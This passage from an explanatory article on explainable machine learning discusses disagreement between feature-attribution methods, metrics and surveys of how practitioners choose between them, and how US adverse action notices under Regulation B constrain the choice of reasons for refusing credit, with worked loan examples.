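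Covering so few properties is risky. In the loan example, a method trained to maximize the mean of sufficiency and comprehensiveness would learn to name every feature. A method trained to maximize overlap would learn to name the guarantor, even for a model that ignored guarantors.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods give more similar explanations, and lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. It takes no position on whether such explanations provide transparency, and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks. The training might produce a model that really is easier to explain, but agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct once a developer has trained for it. Even without such training, two methods can agree and both be wrong, so Nauta and colleagues class agreement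 between methods as a measure of coherence.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by holding back at least one metric that the developer didn't train on, and by fixing the decision rule before seeing the scores. Fixing the rule in advance also guards against providers exploiting ambiguity to select explanations that are difficult to contest, a problem that Shanklin and colleagues mention in a legal context.

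### When explanation methods disagree

Practitioners often have several explanations of one prediction and no agreed rule for choosing among them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attribution at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed.

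Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales. They looked at which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. One gave the example of two explanations of a refused loan, where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. This person would trust the model's prediction if given the first explanation but not the second, which is a judgement of plausibility.

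Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

where k is the length of each list. Rank agreement counts only features that also have the same position. Suppose one method ranks debts, income and age as the top three reasons for a refusal, and another ranks debts, postcode and income. Their feature agreement is 2/3, but their rank agreement is 1/3, because only debts has the same position in both.

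They then compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of pixels or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

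The measures need careful interpretation. The COMPAS data has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6 there, even if both methods rank features at random.

Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Only the second pair also takes the feature's value into account. Krishna and colleagues leave the causes of disagreement to later research, but this pattern suggests that some methods disagree because they measure different things.

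To see how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations each, all from the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose the SHAP explanation 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- they thought one method better in general, for instance because of its theory or because it was newer (33%)
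- one explanation fitted their intuition better (32%)
- they considered LIME and SHAP the right methods for data in tables (23%)

None of these reasons involves testing whether the chosen explanation is faithful to the network. Theoretical support for a method in general doesn't show that it worked on this prediction.

The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or showed no idea how to resolve disagreements. It comes from the 14 participants who said they had met the problem at work. Half had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and 36% had no answer. The other two (14%) suggested measuring fidelity. That would be an improvement, but it still requires choosing a metric, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are many.

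Later evidence suggests that habits haven't changed much, though both samples are small. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 people, 52.9% chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 47.1% because it was popular, while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Nearly a quarter said they hadn't known which method to choose. Respondents mentioned feature attribution methods 24 times, naming 16 different ones.

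Disagreement can also affect what people do with explanations. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, a 2025 study, gave learning-science experts inconsistent explanations of students' performance. As the explanations and predictions became less consistent, the experts selected fewer features to act on. They also tolerated disagreement better between human teaching assistants than between highly accurate models, even when the information was identical.

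Some researchers now argue for studying disagreements before trying to remove them. *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on visual tools for comparing explanations, treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) considers different types of model that make the same predictions but receive different attributions. The disagreement may then come from the lender's choice of model, and no explanation method will remove it.

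The same paper describes a 2023 proposal to combine competing explanations into a "consensus partial order", a ranking that can leave some features unranked relative to each other. For example, if every explanation ranks debts first but they disagree about the order of income and age, the consensus would place debts above both and leave them unordered. This avoids inventing a ranking that the evidence doesn't support, but it doesn't help a lender that has to choose between income and age for the last line of a letter.

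### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders face this choice when they refuse someone credit, because by law they must send an adverse action notice that states the "principal reasons". This requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B implements it. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to test how far a legal setting can justify the choices behind a measure of faithfulness.

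Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, as they quote it, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. In Co-12 terms, the notice must be correct, and it must be complete for the principal reasons. It needn't describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so the law doesn't require a full account of the model.

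The law's purposes support the same reading. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. That works only if the notice is faithful, because a lender could otherwise give an innocent reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic. Rewarding plausible reasons, as the mean of all four scores does in the loan example, would work against this purpose. The notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances.

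In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the regulation, said the duty applied in full to complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither the withdrawal nor a 2026 rule that changed other parts of Regulation B affected the requirements their analysis depends on.

They examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. A program starts from the reference profile, switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk. It averages each factor's results over every possible order of switching, and the notice names the factors with the largest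 averages.

The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose a model scores people by their income in thousands of pounds minus their debts as a percentage of income, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. The applicant has an income of £30,000 and debts of 45%, so she scores −15.

| Reference profile | Points lost on income | Points lost on debts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved: £35,000, debts of 30% | 5 | 15 | Debts |
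| Comfortably approved: £80,000, debts of 25% | 50 | 20 | Income |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting favours a reference close to the approval line, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. One example method in the official interpretation compares an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

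This is a good argument from the purpose of the notice, but it doesn't show that the law requires such a reference. The official interpretation also accepts the average of all applicants as a comparison, and says lenders don't have to use any particular method.

The setting is a less useful guide when factors matter only in combination. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, missed payments add 3 to an applicant's risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. When the program switches the factors one at a time, whichever of these two it switches later adds the whole 4. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 2.

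| Factor | Average under the procedure | Fall in risk score if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score more than correcting either of those. If the lender had recorded the utilization figure wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

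Ranking factors by the right-hand column would solve this case, but it counts the joint effect twice. Like other tests that change one feature at a time, it also assigns no effect to either of two bad factors when one alone is enough to trigger a penalty. This happens in the three-feature loan model for someone with neither a good income nor a steady job, because gaining only one of them adds nothing to the score.

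Shanklin and colleagues therefore say that a lender who uses the procedure's ranking has to explain why shares of a joint effect should decide which reasons appear in the notice, and how the notice still helps applicants find errors. They don't offer a replacement ranking, and they leave the procedure's other design choices, including how it combines the comparisons into one score, for future work.
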